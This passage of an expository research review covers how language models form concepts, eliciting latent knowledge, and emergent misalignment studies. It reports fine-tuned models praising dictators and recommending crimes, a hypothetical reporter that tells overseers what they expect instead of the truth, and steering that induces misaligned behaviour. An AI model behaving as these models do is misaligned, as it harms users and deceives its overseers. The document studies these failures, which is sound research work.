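A prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues used this to test whether context alone can reorganise familiar concepts. They assigned common words to the points of a graph and gave the model a random walk on it.

Suppose a three-by-three grid has "apple, bird, car" in its top row, "sand, lamp, milk" in the middle and "bell, rope, fish" at the bottom. A walk might begin "apple sand lamp bird car milk". The model gets no description of the grid, so to predict the next word it has to work out from the walk which words can follow which. The words' ordinary meanings don't help.

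*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the experiment with four models of 4 to 27 billion weights. As the walk grew longer, the models' representations of words that were neighbours on the grid generally became more similar, although in some cases the new arrangement later broke down. One measure of this is the Dirichlet energy, which in its simplest form is

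E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the representations of two neighbouring words and the sum covers every neighbouring pair. If three words in a row have representations at 0, 5 and 1 on a line, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. It would also fall to 0 if all three moved to the same point, so the researchers used a second measure that compares distances between representations with distances on the grid.

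A model can predict the next word without representing the grid by finding the last place the current word appeared and copying the word that followed. For this reason, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, marks the point in each walk at which copying becomes possible. Good predictions after that point are weak evidence of a new representation, so the geometry of the activations matters more.

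In the replication, models that had the new arrangement often could not apply it flexibly to a new task, so they possess the grid only to a limited extent.

### Whether a new combination is a new concept

In most of these gains, the model combines things it already had. For example, a model that learned to chain 10 operations learns to chain 15, or a model learns new relations between familiar words. Whether such a combination counts as a new concept depends on which of the four senses of "hypothesis space" we use.

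Later training and context do not add concepts in the *expressible* sense. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the architecture, and a prompt doesn't even change the weights. The only exception is raising the token limit, which can extend what a transformer can express by allowing more intermediate steps.

In the *reachable* sense, the answer depends on the procedure used to reach the concept. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's base model almost never produced a correct solution with 15–20 operations in 128 samples, so these solutions were effectively unreachable by sampling. Training on problems with 11–14 operations did make the model able to produce them, but this was possible from the start only because pretraining had supplied the individual operations.

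Reinforcement learning clearly changes which solutions a model is likely to produce. If the probability of a correct solution rises from 2% to 75%, the model needs about 5.2 fewer bits of information to arrive at it, and Rule and Piantadosi would count this as partly gaining a concept. On this view, Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with learning new concepts, because making an existing solution much more likely is one way to learn a concept.

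It is harder to determine whether the model comes to *possess* a new concept. It can solve a problem with 14 operations by writing 14 familiar steps, without forming any representation of the whole. To possess the combination as a concept, it would need a single representation that it could use in further computation, like the named chunks of the five-symbol mind. Researchers could test for this by finding a representation in the trained model that the base model lacks, then removing it to see whether the new ability disappears.

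Du and colleagues ran a test close to this one on a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing the features from a model trained with reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. But the base model already had these features. They became less active as its solution went on, and the trained model had learned to keep them active. Forcing them to stay active in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added.

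## Whether people can acquire the concepts a model uses

Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation swaps can locate a representation inside a network, but an investigator still has to understand what it represents. People also have built-in limits on what they can learn, so a model might use concepts that nobody studying it could acquire. Philosophers have debated a general version of this possibility for decades, and researchers have recently begun to test it.

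### The cognitive closure thesis

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never give it a grasp of that property. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because no other observer in our position could do better. The obstacle must also be impossible to overcome in principle, not just for lack of time or money, and it must rule out every way of reaching a true theory.

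The usual argument for closure starts from other animals. A dog will never understand prime numbers, the rules of chess or the properties of electrons. Natural selection shaped the human brain, too, for survival and reproduction, not for understanding the universe. So there are probably truths that people can never understand either. Noam Chomsky considers this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. He distinguishes problems, which people could solve, from mysteries, which they never will because the mental abilities behind science have a limited range.

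Fodor reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He argued that any finite mind has some built-in structure, which limits the representations it can process, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This argument is separate from his claim that nobody learns a new concept. The argument also applies to networks, and the single unit that can't compute XOR is a clear example, but people and networks need not have the same limits.

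McGinn goes further than the others by listing particular mysteries, including consciousness, free will and the self. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and he thinks consciousness can't be understood that way. On his view, such problems defeat people because they happen to be a bad match for the human mind, not because they are especially difficult in themselves.

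### What people can reach with tools

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn relies mostly on the bewilderment philosophers feel when they think about consciousness, which is evidence only of the second kind. Physicists find quantum mechanics bewildering too, yet they use it to predict experimental results very accurately.

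*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but anyone can work out its properties. Each corner has four coordinates, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner, one for each coordinate that can change, and every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

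Boudry and colleagues also object that the closure thesis concerns a single brain working without help. Writing extends people's memory, and computers run climate models that nobody could work through by hand. People also divide the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Metaphors help as well, and one can build on another. Newton explained a planet's orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets in orbit.

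Boudry and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how easy it is to underestimate what people can come to understand. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago, note that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be limited in the way an adding machine is, while people with their tools are more like a universal computer, which is close to Rule and Piantadosi's view. If human inquiry does have limits, they expect progress to become slower and more expensive rather than stop suddenly. They conclude that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would help.

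McGinn has not shown this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But the reply doesn't establish that people can acquire any particular concept. The history of science records the concepts people managed to form, and any they couldn't form would be missing from it. The reply also doesn't establish how long acquiring a concept would take. With the right tools, people might eventually understand a model's concept, but long after they had to decide whether to release the model.

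Neural networks also complicate the distinction between having a theory and grasping it. Investigators who have all of a network's weights can calculate its output for any input, so they have an exact description of it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody considers this enough to understand the network. Investigators need concepts that let them predict what the model will do in situations they haven't tried, but they don't need an intuitive picture of it.

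### Eliciting latent knowledge

In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a version of this problem for AI. They called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned, even when people can't check them.

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video in detail, the model may need to keep track of the theft. Its activations would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

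An obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to read these activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers for training. But the reporter could learn either to translate what the model represents into human terms or to predict what a person watching the video would believe and give that answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Answer from a translator | Answer from an imitator of people |
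|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples cover only the first two rows, both reporters get every example right, and the network's inductive bias determines which one training produces. Similarly, OR and XOR both fit the data when the last row of the XOR table is missing. But adding the missing row for the reporters could make things worse, because unless people notice the picture, they will label that case "yes", and then only the imitator fits the data.

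In this example, the model represents where the diamond is. It might instead predict the video by tracking quantities that don't correspond to objects. The reporter would then have to construct a representation of the diamond from those quantities rather than look one up. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in this worst case, though they did not claim that the case was likely.

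### How different a model's concepts might be

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They point out that a single meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response, and nobody knows how to reason about why. Their other example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished expert commentators, and the researchers suspect it depended on a general pattern that people had not thought of.

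They also warn that using a human word for a model's concept can hide differences between the model's concept and ours. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Its activations matched human judgements reasonably well on a standard test, but the name makes it easy to assume that the unit matches the human concept of sentiment in every case.

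The best evidence against a complete mismatch between human and model concepts comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network after training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could not have copied these concepts from people. Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect them to share even more human concepts. The evidence that separately trained networks develop similar representations also counts against a complete mismatch.

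McGrath and colleagues' probes tested only for human concepts, so they show that human and machine concepts overlap, but not how many machine concepts people lack. Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to disappear as models improve, because larger models already handle many more human concepts than earlier ones did. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap may narrow while models are catching up with people and widen once they are ahead. Nobody has measured the gap well enough to settle the disagreement.

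### Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't, and tried to teach them to people. Chess suits this purpose because AlphaZero plays better than any human and people have recorded centuries of chess knowledge. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

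Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one learner can pass to another to help it solve a task. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations. To find concepts it acquired late in training, they compared a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero and kept only the positions where the two preferred different moves.

For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse continuations that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v that satisfies

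v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation t steps into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is its activation at the same step of a rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the directions that satisfy the conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to set most weights to zero.

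Suppose activations consist of two numbers. The preferred continuation goes through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the rejected one through (1, 1) and (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) meets the conditions, because 3 ≥ 1 and 4 ≥ 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, because 2 is less than 3. AlphaZero's preference therefore goes with whatever the first number represents. (A direction of all zeros would also meet the conditions as written, so a working version needs the difference to be greater than zero.)

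Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people already have. The directions it found for a set of strategic themes met the conditions in about 92% of new cases at the layer they mainly studied. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along these directions also made it better at solving puzzles on the same themes, so the network was using them. This causal test did not cover the new concepts.

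### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the directions the search produced were useless, either because people already knew the concept or because it applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues removed them with two filters.

The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that exemplify it and chose as the student the latest version whose favourite move matched the final AlphaZero's in less than 20% of them. They trained this student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students improved much more on a concept after training on examples of it than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

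To filter concepts for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and 17,184 from human games through the network and compared the activations. At one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's set consistently rebuilt it more accurately.

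For example, suppose a concept is the direction (0.6, 0.8), human games vary only along (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games vary only along (0, 1). Rebuilding the concept from the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, and rebuilding it from AlphaZero's leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

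Both sets of activations used for the novelty score come from AlphaZero's network, so the score reflects the positions people reach in their games, not what they think about them. The filter could therefore count an idea as new to people when grandmasters understand it but rarely have the chance to use it.

The teachability filter matters more for the question of closure. Before any person saw the concepts, it removed those that were hard to learn from examples, which are the ones most likely to be beyond people. The grandmasters' results therefore can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The 97.6% isn't an estimate of the share people couldn't learn either, because the filter also removed directions with no general use.

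The student was also a network rather than a person, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a person may be very different from teaching a network. The student had AlphaZero's architecture and much of its training, so it might easily learn a concept that no person could. It might also fail to learn a concept that a person could understand.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world championship titles of some kind. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase of the experiment. In phase 1, they chose a move for each puzzle. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. In phase 3, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

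Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on one concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, this player moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position is the same except that Black's pawn has advanced, a small weakness that lets White give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position.

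The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Provoking a pawn this way is a familiar idea, but Schut and colleagues think the new element is the plan to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage.

Teaching did not always work. For a concept that involves giving up material to gain space, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a phase 1 puzzle but rejected its move in a phase 3 puzzle. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

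All four players improved, but this is weak evidence that the teaching helped. If teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The phase 3 puzzles may also have been easier, since the players did not all get the same ones and no one tried them without being taught first.

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. A grandmaster might simply become more willing to play surprising moves after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would help rule this out. Schut and colleagues used this comparison for the student networks but not for people. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments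 and then chose another.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is slightly more cautious than the preprint. Schut and colleagues write that the results "suggest" an improvement, where the preprint has "show". They also write that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. So a player might learn to find moves that use a concept without being able to say what those moves have in common.

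The new concepts also seem closely related to old ones. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas, such as space and piece activity, in ways that break the usual rules of good play. In Fodor's terms, the grandmasters may have learned new complex concepts made from ones they already had. The study doesn't test whether people could acquire a machine concept that isn't made from concepts they already have.

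The experiment is evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman system's internal representations. It is less informative about ordinary investigators, because the participants were among the best chess players in the world and so needed to learn relatively little to follow AlphaZero. They also had a reliable source of correct answers. Investigators in the vault example have no such source, because they are trying to find out whether the answers they get are true.

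### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts through examples, without naming them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words (neologisms), some for human concepts that a model needs to learn and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. For example, calling OpenAI's unit "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the unit may not track what they mean by sentiment.

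They argue that words stay in use only if they are general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative, which is the level of detail people need to talk about a network. One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express anything. They reply that people who had no word for "house" could describe one each time, but would find it hard to build on the idea with words such as "houseboat". They concede that naming a concept doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it.

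Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers added a new token and trained only its embedding. The training examples had the form "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap, followed by a response that showed the intended concept. Training made such responses more likely and the model's usual responses less likely.

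They trained words for seven simple concepts, each on 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result with the new word − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The word scored 98%, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences.

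The researchers also asked Gemma what its new words meant. To check the answers, they replaced each new word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions, which a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
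|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe those words. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues caution that Gemini may sometimes have drawn on how Gemma wrote its answers, such as its overuse of "like", instead of what the answers said about the word.

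Some of the synonyms worked on the model but would puzzle a person. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been given the new word.

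Some of the odd synonyms seem to reflect the words that the new words' embeddings started from, as well as what training added. Each embedding started as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect on its use of "like". Its synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

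The example of "lack" also shows a limit of the replacement test. A description passes if it has the right effect on the model, whether or not a person can understand it. If an investigator read "lack" as a request for missing or incomplete information, the test would not reveal the mistake.

In most of these experiments, people chose a concept they already had, such as flattery, and taught it to a model. The researchers also trained a word for a concept closer to a machine's own, answers that are more probable than a reference answer according to a Gemini model. People can't easily judge whether an answer qualifies by reading it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt instead. When the request also asked for short answers with many numbers, the combined score was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples.

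Gemma had therefore learned to follow another model's preference, but no person had learned what it was. To test the other half of the proposal, researchers would have to coin a name for something that a model represents but people can't describe, show people examples of it, and check whether they could recognise new ones. They would also need a comparison group that studied unrelated examples, which the chess experiment lacked.

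## What misaligned models show about the concept of misalignment

Researchers who look for misalignment in a model's activations assume that the model groups harmful behaviours together roughly as people do. It might instead represent bad code, dangerous advice and threats separately. The main evidence on this question comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave harmfully on many other subjects.

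### Insecure code and its controls

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and later described it in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a hidden security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. In some answers it praised dictators or recommended crimes.

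Bad code alone doesn't explain the broad misalignment. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used nearly identical flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, so the difference came from what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and did not find this difference. The table combines its results with those of Betley and colleagues and one result from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). For each result, another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored low on alignment and was still reasonably coherent.

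| Model | Fine-tuning data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 chosen in advance | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | The same 8 | 1.8–5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The same code for a security course | The same 8 | 4.5–8.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice | The same 8 | 4.5% |

The studies used different judges, so small differences between models mean little. Even in GPT-4o, most answers were not misaligned, and the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions.

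Harmful intent may not be necessary either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Almost any further training can erode earlier safety training, which may explain some of the effect.

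### Features for bad characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They began by showing that the effect extends beyond code. Fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect of this kind of fine-tuning.

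They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and *steered* the original model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token.
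3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same directions in the fine-tuned models, which made those models less misaligned.

The most effective feature was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was also active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning the model a role. In their main comparison, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

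The other nine features concern sarcasm, satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and various kinds of fiction. The features also affect different behaviours. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did. Wang and colleagues found that the ten directions were more similar to each other than random features are, but not equivalent. So GPT-4o appears to have several related concepts for kinds of speaker, none of which corresponds exactly to "misaligned".

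An autoencoder trained on pretraining text has a fixed dictionary, so it could miss a feature that fine-tuning created. The experiments show that existing features have a large effect, but don't rule out new ones.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They also found that fine-tuning weakened features connected with being an assistant.

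Wang and colleagues found more evidence that the concepts existed beforehand. They used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers in a few narrow subjects, and it too became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Rewards carry far less information than a set of example answers, so they could hardly have taught the model what a villain is like.

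### Directions for misalignment

Other researchers have looked for a single direction without an autoencoder. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a misaligned model's average activation over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) computed what they call *persona vectors* by instructing a model to be evil or to be kind and taking the difference between the resulting average activations.

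Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) for misaligned answers and (1, 1) for aligned ones, the difference is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to an activation pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Removing the direction of (2, 0) sets the first number to zero in every activation, so later layers can't use it.

Soligo and colleagues found that adding their direction made models more misaligned, and removing it made them less so. They also found that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Chen and colleagues found that adding a persona vector produced the matching behaviour for traits such as evil, flattery and making things up. The vector for evil could be split into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so it is no more primitive than EINSTEIN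 was in GPT-2.

These results suggest that a model has one general representation of misalignment, which different kinds of bad data activate. Li and colleagues argue that the directions were similar partly because the datasets all consisted of requests for advice. They compared directions from a wider range of training data, including a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

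| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

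Training on odd but harmless tastes in music led to nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. Training on the same medical advice rewritten as code led to a noticeably different direction. Misalignment rates were also 52.5% lower on average when the data was written as code instead of advice or conversation.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. If both directions represented a general concept of misalignment, the second removal should have lowered the rate too.

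This is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every kind of training data. It is weaker evidence against a shared concept, because a direction calculated from averages reflects every difference between the two sets of answers, including format. The toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on either code or advice, which suggests the two kinds of training can have something in common.

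### The same structure before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning uses a concept that the model already has, researchers should be able to find it first and then block it. Nadaf tried this on Qwen2.5-14B. He ran the model twice on the same answer, once after text describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after text describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations on the answer therefore reflected how the speaker was described.

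He did this for answers in four subjects and extracted four directions for each subject. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. The directions for code overlapped with those for the other subjects about as much as those did with one another. These results fit a general concept of misalignment better than Li and colleagues' results do, perhaps because he kept the words the same.

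Nadaf combined these directions into one set and tested its effect on fine-tuning:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data | 27.7% |
| Directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

The model seems to *possess* a concept of a reckless speaker before fine-tuning, since later computation uses it. But when Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, only about 36% of the misalignment went away. The directions matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for carrying it out.

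Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the result is less specific than it looks. This is unsurprising, because bad advice is reckless, and a model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to imitate one in any subject. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't establish that the concept came from pretraining.

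### Why training finds the general solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

A small calculation shows how training can favour the general solution. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is b + wm, where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Both b and w start at 0, and fine-tuning on medical questions raises the tendency on those questions to 2. Only the sum b + w affects the error, so gradient descent changes both numbers equally and stops at b = 1 and w = 1. The tendency on all other questions equals b, so it rises to 1 even though the data included none of them. The narrow solution, b = 0 and w = 2, would fit the data equally well, but its squared weights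 add up to 4 instead of 2.

Soligo and colleagues studied the real version of this problem in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), and had to force the model to learn the narrow solution. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they added a KL term, like the one in reinforcement learning, to penalise changes in the model's answers to other questions. In the small example, such a penalty holds b at 0, so w has to rise to 2.

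The general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one: it reached a low training error with a smaller change to the weights, and its error rose less when the weights were disturbed. The narrow solution is therefore *expressible*, and *reachable* with the penalty, but ordinary training *favours* the general one. This resembles the simplicity bias of small networks, except that here simplicity depends on concepts learned in earlier training. A model that already has a direction for harmful speakers can become harmful in general by strengthening that direction, but to become harmful only about medicine, it must connect the direction to the subject.

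Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could find the narrow solution if the size of the training steps rose and fell differently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various step-size schedules, then looked for a run that had both a lower training error and better behaviour on other subjects than another run. On the largest sets of test questions, the biggest such advantage in behaviour was only 1.5 to 4 points out of 100. Changing the step sizes did not lead to the narrow solution, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

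The researchers also tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions it will answer harmfully afterward. For each question, they measured how far the activation lay along each of 150 random directions and used the squares of these values to predict the alignment score after fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. This worked both for the base model and for the version that the researchers went on to fine-tune, so earlier training partly determines where the misalignment will appear. The fine-tuning data also matters, because different harmful datasets affected different questions.

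Li and colleagues found a simpler predictor. They averaged the original model's activations over the harmful training prompts and measured how far each new prompt lay from that average. Prompts closer to the average drew more harmful answers after training. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell with distance. They calculated this from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. The result still shows that "broad" misalignment is uneven, and that where it spreads depends partly on how closely the original model's activations for a prompt resemble those for the training data.

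### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, propose a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in human writing, because it can't predict their words well otherwise. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks to a user. The researchers credit the general idea to earlier writers.

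On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and the model updates on it roughly by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A careful programmer inserts an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters insert it equally often, so the probability of malice stays at 1%.

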